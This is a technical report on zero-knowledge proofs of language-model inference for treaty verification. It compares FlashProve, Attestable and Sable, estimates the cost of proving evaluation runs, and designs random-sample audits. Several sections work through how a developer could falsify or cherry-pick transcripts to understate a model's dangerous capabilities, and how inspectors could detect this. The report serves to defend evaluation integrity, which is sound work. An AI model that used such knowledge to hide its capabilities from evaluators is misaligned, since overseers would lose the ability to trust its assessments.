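| 64 | about 531 s | 8.3 s | 123 |

Going from 1 request to 24 adds 164 seconds, about 7 seconds per extra request. That leaves about 52 seconds per batch that do not depend on the number of requests. Based on these two numbers, a batch of 64 should take 509 seconds, 4 percent less than the measured time. Larger batches would therefore increase throughput only a little, because even without the 52 seconds the prover would reach only about 140 tokens per second.

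The batch of 64 is also unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, according to the performance guide that Razzaq cites, so 24 is the practical batch size on this hardware. A developer with thousands of stored transcripts can always fill a batch, but an inspector spot-checking a single answer has to wait 58.8 seconds for a proof that takes more than six times as much processor time as it would in a batch.

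### What the 110 tokens per second are

In Anthropic's main test, each proof covers a full forward pass over 1,024 positions but checks only one output token, the one that follows the prompt. The speed of 110 tokens per second is based on all the positions in the pass, nearly all of which belong to the prompt. The prover therefore checks one answer token every 9.3 seconds.

Anthropic also tested proofs that check every token of a reply. 孙 reports that these proofs took no measurably longer. This fits Solberg's count of lookups, in which choosing tokens was a tiny part of the work. The speed was 39.1 reply tokens per second. If the batch again held 24 full requests, each contained about 360 reply tokens and 660 prompt tokens.

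Dividing the total number of positions in the prompt and answer by 110 therefore gives an estimate of an evaluation's proving time, whether the answer has one token or several hundred. The transcripts must be close to 1,024 tokens long, because the measurements are for requests of that length and shorter ones may not take proportionally less time. A long answer also needs the optional check on every token.

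### How the overhead fell below 100

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100 GPUs. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as running the model on them. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio rose to about 94. The prover was no slower, but vLLM uses its hardware more efficiently when it has more requests to work on.

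These ratios are far below the 1,000 or more that researchers considered typical as recently as March 2026, but they depend on several choices:

- The vLLM time covers only the reading of the prompt. Writing an answer takes more processor time per token. If an answer took five times as much to write as to read, for example, the overhead on that part of the transcript would be between 14 and 19.
- The ratio of 72 applies to batches of 24. For requests proved one at a time, it would be about 450.
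- vLLM ran a version of Maverick with 8-bit floating-point numbers, while FlashProve used 4-bit weights in an integer model.
- The ratio counts graphics processors only. It leaves out the 24 processor cores, the host memory and the commitment.

The earlier overhead figure for zkLLM, up to 4,700, assumes that inference runs at the chip's peak speed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at its peak it would run Maverick on 24 requests in 0.84 seconds. By this measure FlashProve's overhead is about 260, about 18 times lower than zkLLM's. The measured ratios of 72 and 94 are lower because vLLM, like other real software, runs well below the chip's peak. They are more useful for planning but are not comparable with zkLLM's 4,700.

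### What FlashProve cannot yet prove

The 1,024-token limit applies to the prompt and the answer together. A 300-token question with a one-letter answer fits, but an answer with 3,000 tokens of reasoning does not. Splitting a long transcript into pieces doesn't solve this by itself, because each piece would need committed values from all earlier pieces.

A longer limit would also increase the computation needed to prove each token. Maverick has 40 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, so a 1,024-token text requires about 1 million attention scores per token. A 16,384-token text would require about 16 million per token if every layer compared each token with all earlier ones. FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second therefore can't be extrapolated to long reasoning or agent transcripts.

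Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove that a model had tried and failed at a task, for example that it spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in a piece of code and found none. A treaty based on capability tests needs this kind of evidence. At 110 tokens per second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100. But because of the 1,024-token limit, they would cover roughly a thousand separate short attempts, and a model that can't find a vulnerability with 1,024 tokens may well find it with 100,000.

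Precision causes a different problem, because developers usually serve their models in floating point, while Anthropic's team converted a public 4-bit release of Maverick's weights to an integer model. At the mismatch rates Solberg measured for FlashProve, 24 to 34 tokens in a stored 360-token reply would differ from the integer model's first choice. A strict check for greedy decoding would reject almost every genuine reply, which is probably why FlashProve applies a looser standard to stored replies.

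That looser standard is acceptable for a customer who wants to know whether a cheaper model wrote the answer. It is less suitable for a treaty, because a developer who wants a low score could exploit the tolerance. The parties could instead require the developer to generate all test answers with the integer model and greedy decoding, and could enforce this with a stricter version of the check.

Proofs of inference also don't show what the developer's other machines are doing. As 孙 points out, a company can prove that it ran a certain model on certain requests while it trains a stronger model elsewhere.

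Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. So far, it has only been used in tests on one model.

### Attestable's result for Gemma 4 31B

Attestable announced itself on 11 August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis published the same week, the company wrote that it had achieved practical zero-knowledge proofs, which people had considered impossible. As evidence, it gave a proving speed of 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens. At that speed, the proof takes about five minutes.

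The most interesting part of this result is the 16K-token limit, which, unlike FlashProve's, leaves room for a long question and thousands of tokens of reasoning. Attestable describes this limit as temporary, along with its other stated restriction, that the model's matrix multiplications must use integers.

However, Attestable labels its figures "alpha results", and noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that outsiders could run. Without knowing the proof system, outsiders can't calculate the soundness error or tell whether several governments could check the same proof. The restriction on matrix multiplications also leaves it unclear how the prover handles softmax and the other non-linear functions, which take up much of the work in other systems. It isn't clear how Attestable checks the choice of each token either, so the figure of 53 tokens per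 second might apply to proving a whole answer or only a forward pass.

An inspector could not accept such a proof under a treaty today, however fast the prover is. A rival state must be able to examine the verifier and the reasons for trusting it. FlashProve at least allows this, because Anthropic published the protocol, the code, and machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees.

### Comparing the two systems

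The models differ too much to compare FlashProve's 110 tokens per second with Attestable's 53. Modular's *Gemma 4 31B* explains that Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so each token uses all 31 billion parameters. Maverick is 13 times larger, but each token uses only 17 billion parameters.

Solberg corrects for this by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and of active parameters. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) by this measure, while zkLLM takes 30.2. The same calculation for Attestable gives about 0.61. Solberg's own prover, Sable, provides a useful third case because it has proved a single text of 16,384 tokens on a model of almost the same size as Gemma:

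| | FlashProve | Attestable | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 31 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens per text | 1,024 | about 16,000 | 16,384 |
| Texts proved together | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 110 | 53 | 41 |
| Picoseconds per active parameter and token | 0.56 | about 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes, according to the company | no |
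| Code available to outsiders | yes | no | not needed for this comparison |

The three results are surprisingly close. This makes Attestable's figure more believable, since a prover with a published design reaches a similar speed on a similar task. It does not confirm the figure, because Sable ran on a different graphics processor, with 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 that zkLLM used, and does not have to hide the weights.

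Some of the remaining differences favour FlashProve, which spreads its fixed work over 24 requests and has very little attention to prove, while Attestable proved one long text. But Gemma's design makes long texts easier to prove. Many of its layers limit each token's attention to a window of 1,024 tokens, according to Vultr's *Gemma 4 31B IT*, and the others cover the whole text. In a windowed layer, a 16,384-token text has about an eighth as many attention scores as with full attention. A prover that reached 53 tokens per second on Gemma would probably be slower on a model of the same size without these windows.

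Active parameters are also an imperfect measure. Solberg also tested Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Per active parameter, these proofs took 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve's. Attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights take just as much work when only a few experts are active, so a model with very few active parameters takes longer to prove than that number suggests.

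Estimates for a larger mixture-of-experts model are therefore safer if they scale the two parts of FlashProve's time separately. Kimi K2 has about 2.5 times as many total parameters as Maverick and about 1.9 times as many active parameters. If the fixed 52 seconds grow with total parameters and the 7 seconds per request grow with active parameters, a batch of 24 requests would take about 450 seconds, or 54 tokens per second. The weights would need about 580 gigabytes of host memory at the same precision. Nobody has tested FlashProve on a model of this size, and the estimate assumes that the larger trace still fits on the graphics processor in batches of 24.

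## Estimating the cost of a full evaluation run

FlashProve's published speed makes it possible to put a price on proving a whole test. The totals below are calculations, because the published measurements are for single batches and not for complete evaluation runs. The basic formula is:

GPU-hours = n × T ÷ v ÷ 3,600 × k

Here n is the number of transcripts, T is the number of tokens in each one (prompt and answer together), and v is the number of tokens that one graphics processor proves per second. The factor k adjusts for model size. It is 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2 for a model with twice as many active parameters. If a test gives the model ten attempts at each question, each attempt counts as a separate transcript in n.

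*FlashProve-Next* labels each of its technical claims by its basis, for example as a measurement, an assumption or a calculation from measured values. The inputs to these estimates also differ in how far they can be trusted:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, v | 110 tokens per second on one H100 | measured on Maverick, in batches of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each |
| Extra time for attention in long texts | 0.48 seconds per billion attention scores | calculated from three proofs by Solberg's prover, on another model and another graphics processor |
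| Size factor, k | active parameters ÷ 17 billion | assumed |
| Number and length of transcripts | varies by case | assumed |
| Price of an H100 | $2.74 to $3.53 an hour | market data from October 2026 |

The second row matters because the measured speed holds only for short texts. Maverick has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. According to Meta's published configuration, 12 of these layers compare each token with all earlier ones, so their 480 heads compute about T²/2 scores each. The other 36 layers divide the text into chunks of 8,192 tokens and compare tokens only within a chunk, so their 1,440 heads compute about c²/2 scores each for a chunk of c tokens. A 20,000-token transcript has two full chunks and one of 3,616 tokens, which makes:

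480 × 20,000² ÷ 2 + 1,440 × (8,192² + 8,192² + 3,616²) ÷ 2 ≈ 202 billion scores

At 0.48 seconds per billion, attention adds about 97 seconds. For 1,024 tokens it takes half a second, which the measured speed already includes.

### What a GPU-hour costs

The price range comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure is an index of actual rentals from specialised cloud companies, and the higher is the median of 36 advertised offers. Prices have probably risen a little since then. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100 became more expensive in the last full week of November, and lists Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour. At these prices, a B200 would have to generate proofs about 3.5 times as fast as an H100 to make them cheaper, but FlashProve's published speeds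 are all for the H100.

A developer with secret weights may not want to rent hardware, because the prover needs those weights in the host machine's memory. If the developer uses its own hardware instead, the rental price roughly measures the value of the other work that hardware could have done. The estimates also assume that the hourly rental price includes the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of memory that FlashProve needs alongside each H100.

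### Five thousand multiple-choice questions

Take a test of 5,000 questions, each filling the whole 1,024-token window and needing a one-letter answer. That makes 5.12 million tokens:

5,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ÷ 3,600 = 12.9 GPU-hours

At the October prices, this costs $35 to $46. Committing to the weights adds 39 minutes. Based on the 72-fold overhead that Anthropic measured, running the model on the same questions without a proof would take about 11 minutes of GPU time.

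This result depends heavily on batching, since proving the questions one by one, at 58.8 seconds each, would take 82 GPU-hours. It also depends on how full each window is. Multiple-choice questions are often much shorter than 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's figures are for full windows, so a 300-token question might take anywhere from about a third of the full-window time to all of it.

By the same method, proving a run of MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, would take 36 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100 to $130. HumanEval's 164 programming problems fit into seven batches, and the proofs take 26 minutes if each prompt and answer together stay within the window. South and colleagues had estimated 528 days for a far smaller model.

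The inspector's share of the work is also small. Pogorelec reports that each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single thread. For 5,000 proofs, the inspector would download 94 gigabytes and spend 29 core-hours checking them, which a 24-core machine could finish in an hour and a quarter if the checks do not slow each other down. Each government that wants to verify the result for itself must repeat this work, but 94 gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

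### One proof per answer or one per token

The estimate for multiple-choice questions relies on each answer being a single token. Suppose instead that the test has 5,000 questions with 500-token answers, and that each question and its answer together still fill exactly one window. The cost then depends on how many answer tokens one proof certifies.

If a proof certifies one token, the developer needs 2.5 million proofs:

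2,500,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ÷ 3,600 = 6,465 GPU-hours

That is $18,000 to $23,000. The inspector would have to download 47 terabytes and spend 14,600 core-hours on checking. If a proof certifies the whole answer, the developer needs only 5,000 proofs, and the run takes 13 GPU-hours again. (Using the 39.1 reply tokens per second that 孙 reports for this setting gives 18 GPU-hours. The replies in that test were probably shorter than 500 tokens, which lowers the number of reply tokens per second.)

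The two methods differ by a factor of 500, which is more than any difference in speed between recent provers. A developer who wanted to show that verification takes too much computation could choose the first method and present a correct calculation. The first method would still be needed under a treaty that required strict greedy decoding, because FlashProve's check on whole replies is looser. With the software as released, that would take 2.5 million proofs.

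Changing the software would make far more sense. The prover has already computed the scores for every position in the window, so strictly checking them all should add little work.

### Five thousand long answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. A run of 5,000 transcripts with 20,000 tokens each has 100 million tokens, for which the basic formula gives 253 GPU-hours. This figure is too low because it is calculated as if each transcript were about 20 separate short texts. In a single text of 20,000 tokens, the later tokens attend to far more earlier tokens than they would in short texts.

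Attention adds 97 seconds per transcript to the 182 seconds from the basic formula. For 5,000 transcripts, the total is about 390 GPU-hours, or $1,100 to $1,400.

The added term is only a guess, because it applies the speed of one prover to another, but FlashProve's own measurements give an upper bound. Each extra 1,024-token request in a batch takes about 7 seconds to prove and contains about a billion attention scores. Attention accounts for only part of that time, since the prover also performs other computations. If it accounted for all 7 seconds, a 20,000-token transcript would take about 24 minutes and the whole run about 2,000 GPU-hours. The true figure for Maverick should therefore lie between 253 and 2,000 GPU-hours, provided that the longer texts do not cause memory problems. At the upper bound, the run would cost at most about $7,000.

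The estimate of 390 GPU-hours seems reasonable given the speeds of two provers that have handled long texts. Attestable's prover reached 53 tokens per second on a text of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze, and Solberg's reached 41. At those speeds, 100 million tokens would take about 520 GPU-hours with Attestable's prover and 675 with Solberg's, though both ran models with nearly twice as many active parameters as Maverick.

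Memory could still be a problem. For a 20,000-token text, each of Maverick's 12 full-attention layers computes about 8 billion attention scores. That is 1.5 times as many as a layer of Qwen2.5-32B computes at 16,384 tokens, for which Solberg's prover needed 72 gibibytes. FlashProve would probably have to divide each layer's attention into smaller parts. Its software also does not accept texts this long.

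If another model has to grade secret answers, a judge the same size as the evaluated model that reads the full transcripts doubles the proving time. If the judge sees only the question, the last 500 tokens of the transcript and 500 tokens of marking instructions, it processes about 1,300 tokens and adds well under a tenth to the proving time. The scoring rule should therefore separate the final answer from the reasoning wherever the test allows.

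### Long documents

Some tests have long prompts and short answers. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes a Stanford leaderboard that tests how well models use long documents. Its five tasks have inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens and include answering questions about a text and summarising it.

One prompt of 200,000 tokens would take about half an hour of GPU time by the basic formula, plus another 1.4 hours for attention. That one question would need about 15 percent as much GPU time as the entire multiple-choice test. A thousand such questions would take about 1,940 GPU-hours and cost $5,300 to $6,900, about three-quarters of it for attention. For tests like these, the number of layers that attend to the whole text matters more than the number of active parameters. If all 48 of Maverick's layers did so, attention would take 5.1 hours per question instead of 1.4.

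### Five hundred agent tasks

Agents produce the longest transcripts. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether agents can fix problems in real software, has 500 tasks. The number of tokens per task varies far more than the number of tasks. 孙 describes Anthropic's example of searching a piece of code for vulnerabilities, which would use at least 1 million tokens. If each of 500 tasks used 2 million tokens, the run would total 1 billion tokens, and the basic formula gives about 2,500 GPU-hours, or $7,000 to $9,000.

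But "2 million tokens" may count the same tokens many times, because an agent sends the whole history again each time it calls its model. If an agent makes 100 calls and each one adds 400 tokens to the history, the final transcript has 40,000 tokens, but the model has received about 2 million tokens of input in total. A developer's usage records might show the 2 million, even though a proof needs to cover only the 40,000, in a single pass.

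Alternatively, the agent may really have read and written 2 million different tokens. Few agents could keep all of that in view at once, so the software would probably start a new context from time to time and carry over a short summary. The number of attention scores then depends on the length of each context:

| What 2 million tokens means | GPU-hours for 500 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calls that share one history of 40,000 tokens | 92 | $250 to $320 |
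| ten separate contexts of 200,000 tokens | 9,700 | $27,000 to $34,000 |
| one context of 2 million tokens | 67,000 | $180,000 to $240,000 |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 700 times the lowest. None of them matches the 2,500 GPU-hours from the basic formula, which would be correct only if the agent started with an empty context every 1,024 tokens. An estimate for proving an agent evaluation should therefore include the length of each context as well as the total number of tokens.

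More GPUs can shorten an evaluation run because each one can work on a different task. But in the last row, a prover that keeps each transcript on one GPU would need 135 hours for a single 2-million-token context, so the result would arrive more than five days later even if the developer had 500 GPUs. Splitting one context across several machines would reduce the delay but would require extra commitments where the parts meet.

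These figures also leave out the work of proving tool outputs. If the agent runs a program and the developer has to prove its output with a zkVM, the simulated processor described earlier, proving a long computation could take more work than proving the model's part of the transcript.

### Larger models

Developers of the most capable closed models generally keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders can only guess at k, with published designs as a rough guide. Kimi K2, for example, has 32 billion active parameters, which makes k about 1.9, and the multiple-choice test would take 24 GPU-hours. Scaling the fixed and variable parts of FlashProve's time separately, which also accounts for Kimi K2's trillion total parameters, gives 26 GPU-hours.

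A hypothetical model with 170 billion active parameters has ten times as many as Maverick, so k is 10. The multiple-choice test would take about 130 GPU-hours and cost $350 to $460. The billion tokens of agent work would take 25,000 GPU-hours by the basic formula.

Attention grows more slowly than the parameter count. If the larger model has 2.15 times as many layers, each 2.15 times as wide, it has ten times the parameters (2.15 × 2.15²) but only 4.6 times the attention heads (2.15 × 2.15). If it also keeps Maverick's mix of attention layers, the 500 agent tasks would take about 58,000 GPU-hours with 200,000-token contexts and about 325,000 GPU-hours with 2-million-token contexts.

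A factor of 10 may be too high even for the rest of the work, because proving time grew much more slowly than the number of parameters in the tests by Sun and colleagues. The factor may be too low for a model that activates a very small share of its weights, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Host memory is likely to become a problem before cost does. If the total number of parameters also increased tenfold, to 4 trillion, the weights would take up about 2.3 terabytes at the precision Anthropic used. Several processors in one machine might be able to share a copy of the weights, but Anthropic's tests used a single H100.

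A treaty would remove most of the uncertainty about k. FlashProve does not hide the architecture, so the inspector would learn the number of layers, heads and experts before the test began. Both sides could then time a few sample proofs on the actual model instead of relying on a ratio.

### The same test with earlier provers

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, proving a run of 5,000 multiple-choice questions would take 1,250 GPU-hours. This upper limit is 97 times the estimate for FlashProve, even though the FlashProve estimate is for a model with more active parameters.

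The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress. zkLLM's measured time was 803 seconds per proof, which lowers the total to 1,115 GPU-hours, and each proof covered 2,048 tokens. If a 1,024-token question took half as long, the total would be about 560 GPU-hours. zkLLM also ran on an A100, which is older and slower than the H100. Even the upper limit of 1,250 GPU-hours would have cost only $3,400 to $4,400 at the H100's price, which any company that trains such a model could have paid in 2024. The inspector would have received less than a gigabyte of proofs and could have checked them in about five and a half hours.

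Nobody regarded zero-knowledge proofs as a practical way to verify frontier evaluations, partly because of their cost. The larger obstacle was that zkLLM had been tested only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and its proof did not cover how each token was chosen.

VerInf handled Maverick's 400 billion parameters, but it was too slow for a 5,000-question test. At 14.3 hours per proof, one DGX Spark would take about eight years to prove all the answers. The proofs would take up 468 terabytes, and checking them would take a 20-core machine ten years.

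### Which runs a developer could prove now

Whether a run is practical depends on who pays for it and how long the other parties can wait. The developer of a frontier model could pay any of the sums below for a test that decides whether training may continue, but a rival that has to wait months for the proof cannot use it to trigger a halt in time.

| Evaluation run | GPU-hours | Cost | Prover available |
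|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 multiple-choice questions, Maverick | 13 | $35 to $46 | FlashProve |
| 5,000 answers of 500 tokens, one proof per answer | 13 to 18 | $35 to $63 | FlashProve, with the looser check |
| Same answers, one proof per token | 6,500 | $18,000 to $23,000 | FlashProve |
| 5,000 reasoning transcripts of 20,000 tokens | about 390 | $1,100 to $1,400 | none for Maverick |
| 500 agent tasks, ten contexts of 200,000 tokens each | 9,700 | $27,000 to $34,000 | none |
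| 500 agent tasks, one context of 2 million tokens each, ten times the active parameters | 325,000 | $890,000 to $1.1 million | none |

The first three runs are affordable, and an existing prover can handle them. They are also the least informative about dangerous capabilities, since a model that has to answer within 1,024 tokens can't do much reasoning.

With 100 processors, a developer could finish the proofs for the reasoning test in about four hours and those for the agent tasks with shorter contexts in about four days. However, no prover with a published design both accepts texts this long and hides the weights of a model this size. Attestable's 16,000-token limit is close to the length of the reasoning transcripts, but it applies to a much smaller model.

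The last run is not supported and would take too long to be useful, though the money might be available. The proofs would take about four and a half months on 100 processors, long enough for the developer to train a stronger model. They would still take 27 days on 500 processors, and adding more would not shorten this unless the prover could divide one context among them.

The developer can commit to all the transcripts and then prove only a few hundred that the inspector picks at random. This reduces the total proving compute roughly in proportion to the share of transcripts picked, but the time for the longest single proof stays the same.

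## Cutting the cost by proving a random sample of answers

The number of answers a developer has to prove depends mainly on the share it could have falsified, and very little on the length of the test. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) makes this point about commercial AI services, where a few thousand proofs can cover billions of requests. In an evaluation run, suppose a developer would have to falsify 200 of 5,000 answers to stay below a treaty's threshold. If it has to prove 74 answers picked at random, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample includes at least one falsified answer, which it cannot prove.

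### Committing to every transcript

The developer first commits to all its transcripts with a Merkle tree. It hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one 32-byte hash, called the root, is left. Changing a single letter in any transcript changes the root.

In a tree with eight transcripts, the developer can show that a text is transcript 3 by supplying the hash of transcript 4, the joint hash of 1 and 2, and the joint hash of 5 to 8. Anyone can then recompute the root and check that it matches. With 5,000 transcripts, 13 hashes (416 bytes) are enough, and the other transcripts stay hidden. If transcript 3 is secret too, the zero-knowledge proof can include this check.

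Each entry should contain the mark the answer received and the question number, so that the developer can't use one answer twice. It also needs a random number, because otherwise an outsider could find out a one-letter answer by hashing every possible letter. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning, adds a random 256-bit number to each record before hashing it.

The inspector also has to know that the marks add up to the declared score. Sampling can't establish this, because one false subtotal could hide the entire difference between the declared score and the true total. The simplest solution is to publish all the marks, which take up 625 bytes for 5,000 right-or-wrong answers. If the list of solved questions is secret, the developer can prove the total in zero knowledge. That proof covers every mark but takes very little computation, because it involves only hashes and additions.

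### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be drawn after the commitment, or the developer could answer only the 74 chosen questions honestly and invent the other 4,926 answers. Knowing how the sampling works then doesn't help the developer cheat. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proves that its detection bound holds even against a cheater who knows the selection policy, because the random numbers are drawn after the root has fixed the data.

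The developer must not control the random numbers that select the sample either. If it derived them from a hash of the root, as a zkSNARK does with its challenges, it could change one entry's random number, recompute the root, look at the new sample and repeat. If each sample had a 5 percent chance of missing its cheating, the developer would need about 20 attempts to find one that did. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a similar search on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt.

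A much larger sample would make this search almost certain to fail. By default, *FlashProve-Next* limits the chance of success to one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. If 200 of 5,000 answers were false, the developer would have to prove about 1,480 answers to meet that standard, instead of 74. Outside randomness therefore cuts the proving work by about 95 percent.

The inspector could supply the random number, but other governments would have to trust that the inspector had not told it to the developer in advance. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a verifiable random function, whose operator can prove that it calculated the number correctly and did not choose it. Another option is a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. States that don't trust any beacon can each commit to a secret number, then reveal the numbers together and hash them into one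 seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one state is honest, but the states must agree on what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its number.

Lim and Yong also warn against giving the developer several tries. It could register many roots and later present the one with the most convenient sample, choose among past beacon values, or start again under a new session number. With a 5 percent chance of escape on each draw, a cheating developer is more likely than not to escape at least once in 14 draws. A treaty should therefore allow only one registered root per evaluation and specify in advance which beacon value will be used, such as the first one published after noon on the following day.

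### What to do about a missing proof

If a developer has falsified 200 answers, a sample of 74 will include about three of them. The developer can't prove those three, so it may claim a technical fault. If the inspector let it replace them with other answers, the sampling would achieve nothing. Counting the three as correct would hardly help either, since it would raise a score of 46 percent to only 46.06 percent.

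If the developer cannot produce a proof, South and colleagues count it as a failed challenge. Under a treaty, one missing proof should invalidate the declared score. The developer could keep trying to prove the same transcript until a deadline. If it still failed, it would have to prove the whole test, so it must keep every transcript until the audit ends.

The penalty for a missing proof should fall only on the developer that fails to deliver it. If a missing proof counted as reaching the threshold and stopped everyone's training, a state that had fallen behind could force a halt by withholding one.

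Such a strict rule requires a prover that almost never fails on honest answers. If one genuine transcript in a hundred could not be proved, an honest developer would complete all 74 proofs only 48 percent of the time. *FlashProve-Next* sets a target of at most one honest failure in about a million responses. Some failures can be seen before the draw, for example when a value leaves its allowed range while the integer model is running. The developer can record those questions in the tree as unanswered, and they count as correct.

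### How many proofs are enough

Suppose that a fraction f of the transcripts is false. One random draw picks a genuine transcript with a probability of 1 − f, and k independent draws all do so with a probability of (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false transcript is therefore:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

This is slightly too low, because the inspector never draws the same transcript twice. Each genuine transcript that leaves the pool makes the next draw a little more likely to find a false one. With N transcripts, of which m are false, the exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

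P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from N. The simple formula never overstates the chance of detection, so it is safe to use for planning.

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false transcript, the number of proofs k must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction of transcripts that are false. This is roughly 3/f when f is small. The formula gives 59 proofs if 5 percent of the transcripts are false and 299 if 1 percent are.

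*ReplayAudit* also describes a version that samples each record independently with a fixed probability p. The detection probability is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With m = 200 false transcripts and p = 1.5 percent, this is again about 95 percent, and the sample requires 75 proofs on average. This version suits tests that run for weeks, because each day's transcripts can have their own commitment and draw.

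These formulas assume that a false transcript always fails the check. If a check catches only a share d of the false transcripts it examines, f × d replaces f. In an extreme example from Guo and colleagues, 10 percent of answers are false and the check catches one in a hundred of them, so an auditor needs about 3,000 checks instead of 29. This matters for FlashProve's looser check on stored replies, because nobody has published what share of deliberately altered replies it would miss.

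### The margin below the trigger

If a treaty sets a score threshold, the smallest f the sample must detect is the gap between that threshold and the declared score. If the threshold is 50 percent and the developer declares 46 percent, hiding a true score of 50 percent or more means falsifying at least 4 percent of the transcripts. Proving 74 randomly chosen answers gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one falsified transcript. For 1,024-token requests proved in batches, this takes about 11 minutes on one H100, compared with 12.9 hours for the whole test.

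The number of proofs rises steeply as the declared score approaches the trigger:

| Declared score | False answers needed, out of 5,000 | Proofs by the simple formula | Proofs by the exact formula | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 29 | 29 | 4.5 min |
| 46% | 200 | 74 | 73 | 11 min |
| 48% | 100 | 149 | 147 | 23 min |
| 49% | 50 | 299 | 290 | 45 min |
| 49.5% | 25 | 598 | 564 | 1.5 h |
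| 49.9% | 5 | 2,995 | 2,253 | 5.8 h |

The sample supports only the claim that the true score is below 50 percent. A developer with a true score of 47 percent who declared 46 percent would still pass all 74 checks almost half the time. This does no harm if the treaty imposes consequences only when a score reaches the trigger.

If the marks are public, the inspector can roughly halve the work. A developer that wants to appear less capable has to turn correct answers into wrong ones, so all the false answers that matter are among those marked wrong. A declared score of 46 percent leaves 2,700 answers marked wrong. If the true score reaches the trigger, at least 200 of them must be false, and 39 proofs are enough. If a state declares a score above the trigger and its rivals suspect exaggeration, the inspector samples the answers marked correct instead.

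The calculation also assumes that every question counts equally. If some count more, falsifying a few of those answers could close the gap. The inspector should then draw each question with a probability proportional to its weight, and f becomes the falsified answers' share of the total weight.

### One dangerous answer among thousands

Sampling works poorly when a single answer matters. A model that produces one working weapon design in 5,000 attempts may be dangerous even though its score is 0.02 percent. If the developer replaces the transcript of that attempt with a failed one, a random sample of 299 transcripts will include the replacement only 6 percent of the time. Finding it with 95 percent probability would take 4,750 proofs.

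Sampling schemes for commercial services usually don't face this problem. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider falsifies at least 10 percent of its answers, because falsifying only a few would save it very little money. A developer hiding a dangerous capability may need to falsify only one answer.

For short answers, it makes the most sense to prove the whole test, which costs less than $50. The reasoning test would also be cheap enough to prove in full once a suitable prover exists.

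When proving every answer would take too much computation, the inspector can divide the questions into groups and draw a random sample from each. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 questions are about making pathogens more contagious, and that this group has its own trigger of 50 correct answers. If the model reaches the trigger but the developer declares only 40 correct answers, the developer must have falsified at least 10 results, and 25 proofs from this group would detect this with 95 percent probability. A uniform sample of the whole test would need about 1,250 transcripts to include that many from the group. For the few questions where one success would be decisive, the inspector can require a proof of every answer.

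### Agent tasks and repeated attempts

Sampling agent tests takes more care because one result can depend on many runs of the model. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, each with ten separate contexts, and the developer has to hide 20 successes. It may only need to falsify one context in each of the 20 tasks and let the model continue honestly from there. That affects 4 percent of the tasks but only 0.4 percent of the 5,000 contexts. An inspector who checked 74 random contexts would catch the developer about a quarter of the time.

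The inspector should therefore draw whole tasks and require proofs of every context in them. For 95 percent detection, this takes 69 tasks, or 690 contexts. Drawing individual contexts would take about 695, so it would save no work.

The same applies if the model gets ten attempts at each question and needs only one success. If only one attempt succeeded, falsifying that transcript hides the success, so each sampled question needs proofs of all ten attempts.

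The inspector should draw tasks individually rather than in related groups. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 software projects with ten tasks each, and the inspector draws seven whole projects. A developer that put all 20 of its false results in two projects would be caught only 26 percent of the time, even though the sample contains 70 tasks. Lim and Yong make a similar point about their own system, which can combine twelve requests in one proof. The twelve requests share a single draw, so they count as one audit.

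A developer could also cheat without falsifying any transcripts. It could run a test 20 times with different random numbers and submit only the worst run, or the best one if it wants to trigger a halt, and every proof would pass. If a model has a 50 percent chance of success on each of 500 tasks, the worst of 20 runs will typically score about 4 percentage points below the average. With 5,000 tasks, the difference is only about 1.3 points. The inspector's seed prevents this if the rules also fix the number of runs beforehand and require all of them to go into the same tree.

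### Is a 5 percent chance of escape acceptable?

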